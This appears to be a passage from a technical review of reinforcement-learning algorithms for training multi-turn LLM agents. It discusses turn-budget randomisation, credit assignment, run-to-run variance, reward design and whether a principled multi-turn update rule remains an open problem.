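An exact policy gradient would teach the agent to submit the quick draft. Its first submissions would get worse, so the agent would score lower than before if judged on them alone or limited to one turn. The FrozenLake measure has a related weakness. It scores each action as if the agent will play perfectly afterward, so it can penalize a cautious detour that suits an agent that still makes mistakes.

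Their remedy, BudgetMix, sets a random turn limit for each group of attempts, from a tenth of the full allowance to all of it, and states the limit in the prompt. The agent in the example could then learn to be careful when it has one turn and quick when it has two. Averaged over all tasks, algorithms and model sizes, BudgetMix raised success by 7.5 points when the agent was allowed a quarter of the turns and by about 1.3 points when it was allowed all of them. It makes the training tasks more like those the agent will face, without changing the update rule.

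Better credit assignment helped less. GiGPO and PPO improved results with short limits on FrozenLake, where states repeat and are easy to value, but not on programming or database queries. Even on FrozenLake, GiGPO's gain may come from its discount of 5% per step, which favours short solutions under any method of credit assignment. With the full limit, GiGPO's average over the four tasks was 1.0 point above GRPO's with the smaller model and 4.9 points below it with the larger. On ALFWorld, by contrast, GiGPO had a large lead.

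### Reasons to distrust small differences

Most of these papers report one training run per method. Chen and colleagues give error margins, but these come from testing the same trained model five times, so they leave out differences between training runs. In the *ProCredit* experiments, also on AppWorld, repeated runs had a standard deviation of up to four points. With a four-point standard deviation, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so even the nine-point drop from dividing by the standard deviation during training could be due to chance.

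The text adventures suggest that runs can vary more than that. Wang and Ammanabrolu also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 60, 80 or 100 demonstrations of the shorter game and tested it on the longer one, where it succeeded 53%, 29% and 55% of the time, respectively. The drop at 80 demonstrations has no obvious explanation.

Tuning can matter more than the algorithm. Wang and Ammanabrolu searched for good settings only for PPO, and the configurations they list for the shorter game scored from 43% to 90%, a wider spread than PPO's 37-point lead over RLOO. They also report two inconsistent figures for PPO on this game with a 12-step limit, 80% and 88%. On AppWorld, PPO was the one at a disadvantage, and Chen and colleagues say their version with a critic needed more tuning. GSPO had a similar disadvantage in the *SeeUPO* comparison.

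Comparisons on small models may exaggerate the differences between algorithms. On the shorter game, PPO's lead over RLOO shrank from 37 points with 1.5 billion parameters to one point with 7 billion. On the longer game, the gap was still 25 points with the larger model, so the differences might return on harder tasks. Apart from LOOP's 32-billion-parameter agent, the models in these comparisons have at most 8 billion parameters.

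The tasks are also short. *RAGEN* allows five turns and the text adventures at most 24 steps. Errors from stale data and changing states grow with episode length, so these tests could easily miss the cases where a correction matters most.

Changes to the reward can have larger effects than changes to the algorithm. On SWE-Gym, a set of real software bugs, Wang and Ammanabrolu's agent, trained with GRPO, scored 4.2% when rewarded only for passing every test and 22% when rewarded for the share of tests it passed. The test set had only 25 problems, and the score appears to be the share of tests passed, which would favor the agent trained on that reward. More frequent rewards weren't always better. In a text adventure, PPO scored 41% with a reward about every ten steps, 29% with one every three steps and 58% with one at almost every step.

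### Is the update rule still an open problem?

Shen and colleagues, who surveyed the field in June 2026, conclude that "a principled multi-turn update rule remains open" for two reasons. First, the states an agent reaches change with every update, so ratios computed under the old policy become outdated, and fixes designed for single responses don't carry over. Second, a reward given at the end has to be divided among many earlier turns.

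They add that the two problems make each other worse. When rewards are rare, most groups contain only failures, so the agent learns nothing from them, stays poor at the task, and continues to earn few rewards. A developer could supply easier tasks, but which tasks are easy enough changes as the agent changes.

The verdict is too strong if taken literally. REINFORCE on whole trajectories is principled because it follows directly from the expected reward, as their own derivation shows, and it needs neither probability ratios against an old policy nor a way to divide up the reward. But it is noisy and discards data that takes a lot of resources to collect. The open problem is to find a principled rule that is also efficient, and to prove something about it that applies to a language model.

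Li, Cao and colleagues claimed theoretical guarantees for RTPO two months after the survey, but these, like SeeUPO's, apply to an idealized algorithm. Both papers' claims are therefore compatible with the survey's, which is about the algorithms people run.

Shen and colleagues suggest that importance ratios and advantages should use compatible units. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows this principle by using whole turns for both, while still adjusting credit between the tokens inside a turn. LOOP's results fit the principle poorly. LOOP gives each trajectory a single advantage, so the matching choice would be a single ratio per trajectory, but that version scored 18 points below the one with a ratio for every token.
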